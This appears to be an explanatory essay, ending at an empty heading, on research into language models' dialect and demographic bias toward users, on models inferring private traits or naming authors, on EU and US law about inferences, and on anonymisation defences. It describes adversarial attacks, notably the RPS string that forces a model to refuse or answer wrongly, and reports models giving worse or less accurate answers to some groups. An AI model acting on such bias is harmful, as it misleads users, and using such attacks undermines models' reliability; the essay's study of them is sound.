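The best-known matched test is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted an older experiment in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. The score for an adjective is the average over all pairs of

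log [ P(adjective | African American version) / P(adjective | Standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.012 after one version and 0.010 after the other, the score for that pair is log 1.2, or about 0.18.

All five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, most strongly associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that surveys had recorded since 1933. When the prompt named African Americans instead, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive. Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models for verdicts in imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of the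 others.

These percentages pool the translated pairs with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, so they partly reflect differences in what people said. Three quarters of the set-ups in the conviction test used GPT-2 or RoBERTa, small models from 2019, but the difference was in the same direction for all four models tested. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes, which is evidence against a general bias against non-standard English. Larger models were more prejudiced against African American English, and training on human feedback made no clear difference.

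Newer models still show the effect, though its size depends on the test. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, nearly all the differences favoured Standard English, but most were small or moderate. When they rated both versions together, DeepSeek's differences grew by about half on average. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

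Naming the dialect in the side-by-side test made the differences larger for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues think this contradicts the 2024 finding that models respond more favourably when race is explicit. I don't think it does, because "this tweet is written in AAVE" describes a way of writing, while the earlier prompts named a group of people. The models also had to rate the tweet's content, not its author. The largest differences in the separate ratings were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which can easily be read as judgements of the wording.

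Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to a comparison of African American English and Standard American English. They measured the probability of adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or flatmate might use. Across ten open models, negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after Standard American English, 13% more probable after Pidgin and 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. As a control, they replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these preferences.

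Some of the Pidgin result looks like a reaction to unfamiliar text. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a flatmate, which no coherent stereotype would do. African American English and Pidgin were also much harder for the models to predict than the two standard varieties. Across the varieties, prediction difficulty had a correlation of 0.92 with negative adjectives, but this is based on only four averages. But the largest effect was that Pidgin made "foreign" more than twice as probable for a neighbour, which looks like an inference about the speaker.

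### Advice after real conversations

Few people write the same message in two dialects, so researchers have also tested how models answer questions after real chats. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed each PRISM conversation before a fixed set of questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The right answers did not depend on who was asking. For example, a doctor had checked the medical questions, and the salary questions gave the job, city, education and experience.

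Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both gave significantly different answers to different groups. In some domains, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Older users got lower salary suggestions and more conservative answers, and were advised to see a doctor less often. But with thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and the largest average salary gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions that the models were least certain about, whose answers are easiest to shift.

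Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with three open models and added 26,521 conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants live in India and the United States. Where suggested salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and peaked at $883. In the other domains, those groups got different answers to at most two questions in 50. But individual conversations could change the suggested salary by up to $20,000.

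That contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, because a gap between two single conversations will nearly always exceed a gap between two group averages. A fairer comparison uses pairs of users throughout. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B suggested to two PRISM users:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

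A change of topic adds $173 to $194, and a change of group adds $4 to $25. Topic clearly matters more, but two users from the same group with the same topic still differ by $1,483, so neither explains most of the variation. (PRISM has only 22 topic labels, and two conversations under one label can be very different.)

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared topic with demographics, emotion, readability and other features of the chats, and topic was also generally the best predictor there. Llama suggested higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about budgets or job hunting. Younger people discuss job hunting more, which helps explain why they got slightly lower suggestions. In the 2025 study, older people got lower suggestions, so the direction of the age gap isn't stable across models.

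The models were poor at recognizing traits in the same chats, so demographic inference is unlikely to be the main cause of the different answers. It could still play a part, since including topic in the analysis reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15%.

### Different signals of the same group

If a model infers that a user is Black and changes its answer as a result, the change should be much the same whichever cue it used. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts on three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement, and measured how each signal changed the answer to each question.

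The changes in answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same. Two different signals of the same race correlated at only 0.66, and dialect agreed least with the others. The 0.98 partly reflects the design, because adding any name or conversation changes the prompt in a similar way. But in GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured White users, so a tester who used only one signal could reach the wrong conclusion about how a model treats a group.

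In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six signals of a user's identity across seven models and found that direct statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler signals. Users rarely state their race or gender to a chatbot, so tests that rely on such statements probably overstate the differences in ordinary use.

### Gender-linked phrasing and a sign-off name

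Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each, one adding features that women use more on average, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and one removing them. Across four models, requests with these features added tended to produce simpler and less formal documents, most clearly for emails and job applications. When the researchers also added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name, the name had virtually no effect.

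Probes on Llama 3.2 3B's activations distinguished the two phrasings with 98.8% accuracy but the two kinds of name with only 71.7%. The first figure is unsurprising, since simply counting words like "maybe" and "isn't it?" could also separate the phrasings. Information about both was strongest in the same layer, which Van Koevering and Field take as a hint that the model treats phrasing as a sign of gender. This is weak evidence, because one layer holds information about many unrelated things. If inferred gender were causing the effect, I would expect a woman's name to produce at least some of it.

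They also checked whether the models simply copied the style of the request. A request's formality explained at most 3.7% of the variation in the documents' formality, and requests with far more polite phrases did not produce politer documents. But documents vary for many reasons, so copying could explain little of the total variation and still account for much of the gap between the two versions. Some copying is normal for language models. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), most models tested used less new vocabulary in their replies than people did, although the chat version of Gemma 3 12B was close to the human level.

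### Steering the estimate of a user's expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether a model's internal estimate of the user can change its answers. They found a direction for expertise in the model's activations by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners, much as Anthropic found its persona vectors. Pushing the activations towards "expert" raised the reading level of answers to work-related questions, and pushing them the other way lowered it. In a hiring task, Gemma 2 2B normally recommended 50% of candidates, but it recommended 75% when pushed towards "expert" and 25% when pushed the other way.

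As with TalkTuner's steering, this shows what effect the direction can have, but not how much the model ordinarily uses it. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, even though steering towards "expert" raised the hiring rate.

Fuentes and Mueller also had users state their income, race or gender. A stated income changed both the internal estimate and the reading level, while race and gender hardly affected the reading level. The users stated these traits, so the experiment doesn't show that a model estimates expertise from the way someone writes.

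### Factual answers for less educated and less fluent users

Simpler language is harmless if the facts stay the same, but Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found cases where the facts changed (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024). They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies. Most of the biographies both stated a trait and imitated a way of speaking, so either could have caused a difference in the answers. In one experiment, however, they kept the wording and hobbies nearly identical and changed only the stated education. The table shows the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

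| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude scored more than 25 points lower with one Iranian biography than with the other, while GPT-4 scored about the same with both. Llama scored lower with every biography than with none, and among the American biographies it scored lowest with the educated one. Any biography may distract a model, so the right comparison is between scores with different biographies.

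Across all the experiments, Claude refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. In some of these replies, Claude seems to have taken the biography as a role to play. When asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." So part of the lost accuracy may come from Claude imitating the user rather than judging what the user should be told.

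The 2026 results from real chats are more reassuring. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that education and English proficiency were among the traits that affected answers least. But they tested three open models and measured only whether answers differed, so they did not check whether the answers were correct. Repeating the test with matched biographies on current versions of Claude and GPT would be a more direct check.

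### Echoing a user's politics

A chatbot might also tell people what their political side wants to hear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated a user's political beliefs back to them. Showing that a model does this is harder when the user has not stated any political beliefs.

Kearney and colleagues used factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, and classed each answer as liberal or conservative. Both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users and more conservative ones to older users, which fits a model that guesses people's politics from their group. They also gave more conservative answers to Black users, although Black Americans mostly vote Democratic. (Most of PRISM's Black participants are from Africa, so the models may not have taken them for Americans.)

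In the 2026 test, the users in the Community Alignment Dataset had reported their own politics. Political leaning was among the traits that affected the models' answers least, but this result averages all five kinds of question and could hide an effect on the political ones. Chat topic again mattered more. The models gave more liberal answers after chats about racism or the plot of *1984*, and more conservative ones after chats about pets or immigration policy.

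Someone who brings up racism may well be liberal, so a topic can also be a clue to the user's politics. Many participants in the same dataset began with one of 560 set opening messages. To separate the effects of topic and politics, researchers could compare liberals and conservatives who began with the same message and check whether the answers to factual questions lean towards each user's side.

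### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers the group and acts on it | Signal one group by name, dialect and direct statement, then remove the model's internal direction for that group | All the signals shift the answers the same way, and removing the direction closes the gap |
| The model reacts to the wording | Keep the phrasing fixed while the user states different groups | The shift follows the phrasing, whichever group the user states |
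| The model follows the topic | Compare groups on one topic, then compare one person's chats on several topics | The gap between groups closes, while one person's answers vary by topic |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. The dialect results probably involve some inference about the speaker, since the dialect evokes particular stereotypes that other unusual English does not. For gender-linked phrasing, a reaction to the wording is the simpler explanation. In real chats, topic is the best-supported cause, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

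### When adapting to the reader is fair

Adapting an answer to a user's traits is useful when those traits affect what the user needs. A child asking about medicine needs a different explanation from a pharmacist, and someone who is learning English may prefer short sentences. Fuentes and Mueller judge traits by their relevance, so profession and education can reasonably change an estimate of someone's expertise, but race, gender and income should not once those are known. Even a relevant trait justifies only some changes. A less educated user may want a plainer explanation of how a vaccine works, but it should be just as accurate.

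When a user has given all the relevant facts, it is unfair for anything else in their writing to change the salary, legal right or medical recommendation the model gives, even if the model never infers which group they belong to. For example, if mentioning a job hunt lowers the suggested salary, younger people will get lower suggestions on average because they mention job hunting more.

Documents that someone else will read are a separate case. A person who asks casually for help with a job application still needs a formal letter, because the employer will read it. Van Koevering and Field therefore suggest training models to write for a document's audience instead of matching the style of the request. The models they tested already adjusted their politeness to the audience.

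## Judging the privacy risk

A chatbot that guesses something about its user may give that user worse advice. Another harm is that someone else can use a model to learn what a writer wanted to keep private. The seriousness of this second harm depends on the model's accuracy, who wants the information, how much money and effort they need to get it, and what happens to the people the model gets wrong.

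### Memorised data, inferred traits and recognised writers

The older worry was that language models would repeat private details from their training data, such as a phone number on a web page. Makhlouf, Marquez and Basyoni (2026) found in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that such leaks increase with model size and with how often the data appears in training. Developers can therefore reduce these leaks by removing personal details and duplicates before training. Staab and colleagues point out that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, while a model can make inferences from any text it is given.

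A model that has never seen the invented post about the closed bridge and the missing bus, or anything else by its writer, can still infer that the writer probably lives in Britain and works in a hospital. There is no record of the writer's country that someone could delete to protect them. If the writer changes "colour" to "color", "lorries" and "Mum" still point to Britain. The post also exposes the writer's mother, who wrote nothing, by reporting her opinion of the bus sale.

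Recognising a known writer is different because it depends on the model's training data. Desai and colleagues warn that deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them. Deletion may help against future models if no copies of the posts end up in their training data.

| Threat | Does it depend on the model's training data about the person? | Does it work on new text? | Effect of deleting an old post |
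|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating memorised data | Yes | No | None on existing models |
| Inferring a trait | No | Yes | Removes one clue, if nobody has a copy |
| Recognising a known writer | Yes | Yes | None on existing models |
| Matching a profile to a public record | No | Yes | Removes one clue, if nobody has a copy |

Researchers have paid much less attention to inference than to memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 92% concerned memorised training data or cryptographic protection for data that people send to a provider. Less than 8% covered trait inference, leaks by AI agents or the compiling of scattered facts. A count of papers doesn't measure harm, but this imbalance may help explain why defences against inference are less developed.

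### The argument from cost

Lermen and colleagues accept that their system mostly uses clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but they are concerned about how little it costs. People who write under pseudonyms have long relied on "practical obscurity", meaning that someone could identify them but would rarely think it worth the hours of work. Their search agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. Counting failed attempts, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6 on Hacker News and $4 to $16 among the Reddit users who had discussed their careers.

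Suppose a human investigator charges $50 an hour and needs three hours per person. A company could afford to investigate a few of its critics at $150 each, but investigating 10,000 people who had complained about it online would cost $1.5 million. With a language model, at $3 each, it could investigate them all for $30,000. Inferring traits costs even less. In 2023, GPT-4 profiled the 520 Reddit users in Staab and colleagues' study for about 4 cents each, so profiling every active member of a forum was already affordable.

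Language models also made these methods more general. Older methods needed data in a fixed format or labelled examples of each trait. A language model accepts ordinary text, and its user can ask about a different trait by changing the question.

The price of running the model doesn't include the work of checking its answers, which may still take a person hours. Anyone who needs the right name, such as a police officer preparing a case, has to do that work, but someone who only wants to harass a critic may skip it. The model therefore saves the most effort for the least careful users.

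### How far the test results apply to ordinary people

The main objection to this argument is that the tests used people who reveal a lot about themselves, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Most people write little in public, and a single chat often reveals too little for a model to do better than always guessing the most common answer. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people from anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia text.

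Inferred traits are also usually too vague to identify someone on their own. Latanya Sweeney estimated that a ZIP code, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A ZIP code with 10,000 residents, for example, would have about 5,000 of each sex. Over 80 years there are some 29,000 possible dates of birth, so most residents would share theirs with nobody of the same sex. But Staab and colleagues counted an inferred age as right if it was within five years, an eleven-year range that would fit about 700 people of the same sex in that ZIP code. Models also usually infer a city instead of a ZIP code.

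This is a good answer to Lermen and colleagues' broadest claim, that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online", but a weaker one to the claim that many people are now at greater risk. A method that identifies only 1% of a million users still identifies 10,000. Posts also stay online while models improve, so one that was safe in 2020 may not be safe now. People who post little in public may still write thousands of emails and private messages. Staab and colleagues include such records in the threat they describe, whether they are obtained legally or not.

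### Who is exposed

For people who post under pseudonyms, the danger often comes from combining information. A post about depression may not harm its writer until somebody links the account to a name. The model itself may recognize very active users, while people who post less are more at risk from the details they mention.

Academic reviewers could face retaliation from people whose papers they rejected. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of published reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, excluding those that looked AI-written. Junior reviewers, who often have the most to lose, may be harder for a model to recognise. Among the private reviews that researchers volunteered to Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers for 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four for 23% of theirs. However, someone whose paper was rejected can often think of a few likely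 reviewers, and the models were not given such a list.

A whistleblower's employer may know which twenty people saw a document and have years of emails from each of them. Simple word counts are good at identifying an author when there are few candidates and plenty of writing known to be by each, so part of this risk is older than language models. A model might also infer facts about the writer from the content, such as that they work nights. Tests on real whistleblowers would be hard to justify, and Lermen and colleagues avoided testing even on ordinary pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts for ethical reasons.

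Releasing research interviews can expose the participants. Before Lermen and colleagues studied Anthropic's interviews with scientists, another researcher had linked six of 24 participants to their published papers, because the redacted transcripts still described their projects. Lermen and colleagues suggest that anyone releasing such data first check whether an AI agent can identify the participants, because nobody can reliably take the data back afterwards.

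Chatbot users often have an account in their own name, so the company learns their traits without having to identify them. One chat may reveal little, but companies can keep years of them. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its storage period from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of training. They also mention that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. Anyone who obtains such conversations can ask another model to profile the people in them.

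### Wrong guesses

A wrong guess can harm someone even though it reveals nothing true about them. An employer might punish the wrong person for a leak. Someone wrongly labelled as gay could be in danger in a country where homosexuality is a crime. The person may never find out about the guess, and correcting it may require revealing private information, such as their actual religion.

Rare traits produce many such errors. When GPT-3.5 guessed sexual orientation from dating essays, it was right for 67% of writers, although 93% of them were straight. Among 1,000 such writers, 70 would not be straight and the model would make 330 mistakes. Even if it recognised all 70, it would label 330 straight people as gay or bisexual, so more than 80% of its "gay or bisexual" labels would be wrong. A current model would probably do better, but it would need very few false positives to be reliable about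 such a rare trait.

A wrong name is most dangerous when the model gives it with high confidence. In Desai and colleagues' tests on public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence for 0.3% of the texts, Gemini 4 Argon for 3.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.1%. DeepSeek made these confident errors about as often as it named the right author. At its measured rate, even Fable would make about 300 of them in 100,000 similar texts.

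### What people expect a text to reveal

People could protect themselves better if they knew what their writing reveals. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well 240 American adults could judge this. (This is a different Wang from the one who simulated mental health chats.) Each participant read four short SynthPAI comments, each chosen because it revealed one of the dataset's eight traits. They rated how likely it was that a language model could infer every trait, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

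The two highest ratings counted as a yes, so someone answering at random would detect 40% of the revealed traits. Participants detected 48%. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. All four traits were detected by 8% of participants and none by 14%, compared with about 3% and 13% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues found no link between a participant's score and their age, gender, education or use of chatbots.

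The comparison with 40% is not ideal, because someone who answered "very likely" every time would detect everything. It is better to compare the answers for traits that a comment did and did not reveal. Wang and colleagues also report a combined score of 0.58, which gives equal weight to revealed traits and to the other seven. This implies that participants correctly ruled out about 68% of the traits that a comment did not reveal:

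(0.48 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.58

Participants therefore said yes to 48% of the revealed traits and to at most 32% of the others, which shows some insight but not enough to rely on. They may also have been right about some traits that counted as unrevealed, because a stronger model might find clues missing from SynthPAI's labels.

After learning which trait each comment revealed, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% were not at all concerned about any. The comments belonged to invented people, so these figures may understate people's concern about their own messages. But the survey's focus on privacy may have made participants more worried than usual.

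### European law on inferred traits

Poor awareness matters legally because privacy law often relies on consent, and people cannot meaningfully agree to inferences they do not expect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to sensitive data. Article 9 bans processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, or that concerns health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Age, location and income are personal data but are not on the Article 9 list.

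In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly (case C-184/20). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A reader could work out someone's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse or partner. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A wrong guess about someone's religion can therefore fall under Article 9 too.

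As models get better at inference, more ordinary text reveals something sensitive, so this broad reading could extend Article 9 to nearly every online post, which would be unworkable. In November 2025, a leaked draft of the European Commission's *digital omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital laws, proposed limiting sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. The statement "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, but a political opinion inferred from someone's browsing history would have lost it (Digital Watch, *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*). The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*).

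The final proposal changed the definition of personal data. According to a summary by Mondaq, the same data could be personal for an organisation likely to be able to identify the individual, but not for other organisations. This distinction is hard to maintain because a company that holds pseudonymous posts may be able to identify who wrote some of them for a few dollars each.

The EU's member states rejected that change when they agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition, add standards for pseudonymised data and let companies train AI on sensitive data under certain safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree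 its own in February 2027. Negotiations on the final text can start only then. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and the campaign group noyb says in *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* that some would narrow the scope of privacy protection. The Court's broad reading of Article 9 therefore still applied in early December 2026.

### American state laws and a right to reasonable inferences

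Ogbogu (2026) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* that US state laws and proposed federal ones still focus on separate records that a person can see, correct or delete. A model's ability to infer a trait is not such a record. This is a fair criticism of deletion rights, but some states regulate the inferences themselves. California's Consumer Privacy Act treats an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences, even those based on public information. Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for inferences about health, religion and similar matters, and Washington's health privacy law covers health information inferred from other data.

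Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed going further in their 2019 article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which are invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify and used for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. Kimi K2.6's guesses about education from single chats were no better than random, so a bank could not use them under this test. Its guesses about English proficiency were more accurate, but an insurer, for example, would still have to explain why they should affect someone's premium.

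One objection is that a company can measure reliability only if it knows people's true traits, so the rule could lead it to collect more sensitive data. Companies may also refuse to explain their methods by claiming trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. "Reasonable" is vague, and a broad version of the right could stop journalists from drawing conclusions about politicians. Testing for reliability doesn't protect people from accurate guesses, which can be the most harmful. That protection would depend on what regulators consider acceptable.

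All these rules work better against companies than against individuals. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, and California's law applies only to businesses. A person who uses a chatbot to profile a former partner may fall outside both. The partner also cannot challenge an inference without knowing it exists.

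## Reducing what a text gives away

A writer can change a text before publishing it to limit what others infer from it. The usual method is to remove names, places and other identifying details. Microsoft's Azure Language Service, for example, recognises names, places, organisations, dates and ages, and a program can then replace them with asterisks.

Software that removes details such as place names leaves many other clues in a text. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who finds the "left shark thing" hilarious and remembers walking over to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so the software has nothing to remove. But "left shark" was a dancer in a shark costume at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

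Counting the removed details is also a poor measure of protection. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. If the software removes only the "25", it has removed half the details, but a reader who knows the iPhone came out in 2007 can still work out the writer's age. Staab and colleagues therefore measured protection by asking GPT-4 to infer the writer's traits from the edited text. On real Reddit profiles, removing details with Azure lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 86.7% to 66.3%.

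### Guess, rewrite and repeat

*Adversarial anonymisation* protects a writer by using a model's ability to infer personal traits from text. One model guesses the writer's traits and explains which clues it used. Another model uses that explanation to delete the clues from the text or make them vaguer. The first model then guesses again from the new version alone. This repeats until the first model can no longer infer the traits, or for a fixed number of rounds.

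Staab and colleagues tested this on 426 PersonalReddit profiles, using GPT-4 for both roles and as the final judge. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of rewriting without the guesses gave less protection than two rounds with them. A program that only paraphrased the text hardly helped, probably because paraphrasing keeps revealing details, such as a mention of the left shark.

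The method hid cities much better than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city for 1.3% of the labels that specified one, compared with 24.6% after Azure's edits. For countries, the figures were 46.1% and 59.2%. Identifying a city usually depends on a few specific references, which a rewriter can remove, while spelling, prices and customs throughout a text may point to a country.

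GPT-4 sometimes guessed correctly from a stereotype, such as assuming that someone who discusses shades of lipstick is a woman, so some of the remaining 41.6% is not a failure of the method. This makes the majority baseline a fairer target than zero.

Each round also removes some of the meaning. Fifty people rated how well rewritten synthetic comments preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Azure's edits scored 0.47 because they replace text with asterisks. The raters judged 93% of GPT-4's rewrites usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of Azure's.

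The most expensive version cost less than 3.5 cents per comment per round at the time. A bigger drawback is that the writer has to send the original text to the company that runs the model. Llama 3.1 70B, which people can run on their own hardware, protected the text almost as well as GPT-4.

### Altering text to mislead or block a model

*Stop Tracking Me!*, by Yan and colleagues (2026), adds two techniques. The first, TRACE, gives the rewriter more precise instructions about what to change. It supplies the words that a small model gives most weight to just before guessing a trait, along with another model's step-by-step explanation of how the text reveals that trait.

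On Staab and colleagues' synthetic examples, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to about 27%. Its advantage over the earlier method depended on which model rewrote the text. When GPT-3.5 did, GPT-4o's accuracy was 39.1% after the earlier method and 28.4% after TRACE. When GPT-4o did, accuracy was 25.7% and 26.7%, so TRACE had no advantage. TRACE did better than the earlier method on real Reddit comments, with accuracy of 30.0% compared with 41.4%, but those percentages imply a test of only about 70 labels.

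Rewriting a comment to hide who wrote it can also remove its subject, as one of the paper's examples shows. In the original, a man in Montreal recalls his teenage love of James Bond films and books, and how he imagined himself in Sean Connery's roles. In the rewritten version, a "person in a city" recalls enjoying "famous movies", with no mention of Bond or Connery. The model changed its guess about the writer from male to female.

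The second technique, RPS, leaves the original text unchanged and adds a string of characters that makes a model refuse to guess. A program finds the string by trial and error, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal. The technique reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 0%. However, Yan and colleagues calculate that someone who guessed at random after a refusal would be right about 13% of the time.

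RPS stops the model from reporting the information, but the text still contains it. After GPT-4o removed anything that looked out of place from the text, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy recovered to 33.9%. A human reader can ignore the added string. The search for a string also requires the model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could not use it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A string made for one Llama model often worked on related ones, but a writer can't know which model a stranger will use.

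Some models answer even after starting to refuse. For these, Yan and colleagues built a version that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, which reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. This is risky for a trait with only two options, because anyone who knows about the method can reverse the answer.

### What writers and ordinary tools achieve

To test whether people can protect a text themselves, Wang and colleagues told their 240 participants which trait each short comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. The rewrites worked 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with a similar instruction. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in messages to chatbots, detected something in only 78% of the comments. Replacing the details with placeholders hid the trait in 24% of those comments, and replacing them with vaguer words did so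 in 12%. This task was harder than the one Rescriber was designed for, which is catching stated details.

Whether a rewrite hid the writer's information depended on finding the right clue. One comment began "MBA felt right" and described the opportunities the degree had brought. One participant hid the writer's education by changing "MBA" to "getting my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which left the education exposed. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model could still infer Munich. A participant hid the city by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

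The researchers sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Rewording was the most common but worked only 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting details, 67% for using more general terms and 71% for adding ambiguity. They chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these are not the success rates to expect in practice. The 71% is also based on only 14 rewrites. Still, the weak result for rewording is consistent with Staab and colleagues' paraphrasing test.

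People would probably do worse outside the study, because they often don't notice which traits a text reveals.

### Why a new style may not hide the author

Hiding who wrote a text is a different problem from hiding the writer's age or city. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to disguise the author's style while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author. The table shows the percentage of texts for which they succeeded, averaged over the two rewrites.

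| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Paraphrasing eliminated more than 60% of correct author identifications for private reviews, but only about 10% of Opus's for papers. The private reviews came from six people, so that result may not generalize to other reviewers. Well-known authors were especially hard to hide. Opus rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the author of 32 of these stories before the rewrites and 27.5 on average after them.

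A rewriter can change a text's style without changing its meaning because there are many ways to say the same thing. In the invented post about the closed bridge, "lorries" could become "trucks" and "Mum" could become "my mother". But the post would still be about a bridge, a hospital ward and a missing bus, and removing those details would remove most of its content.

A research paper has the same problem, since its main contribution may identify its author, as can a story's plot and themes. When Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of a story in *The New Yorker*, its stated reason was the combination of syntax and subject matter, and a paraphrase changes only the syntax. Age and city are often incidental to what someone wants to say, so a writer can remove them and lose less of the meaning.

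### Refusals by the model

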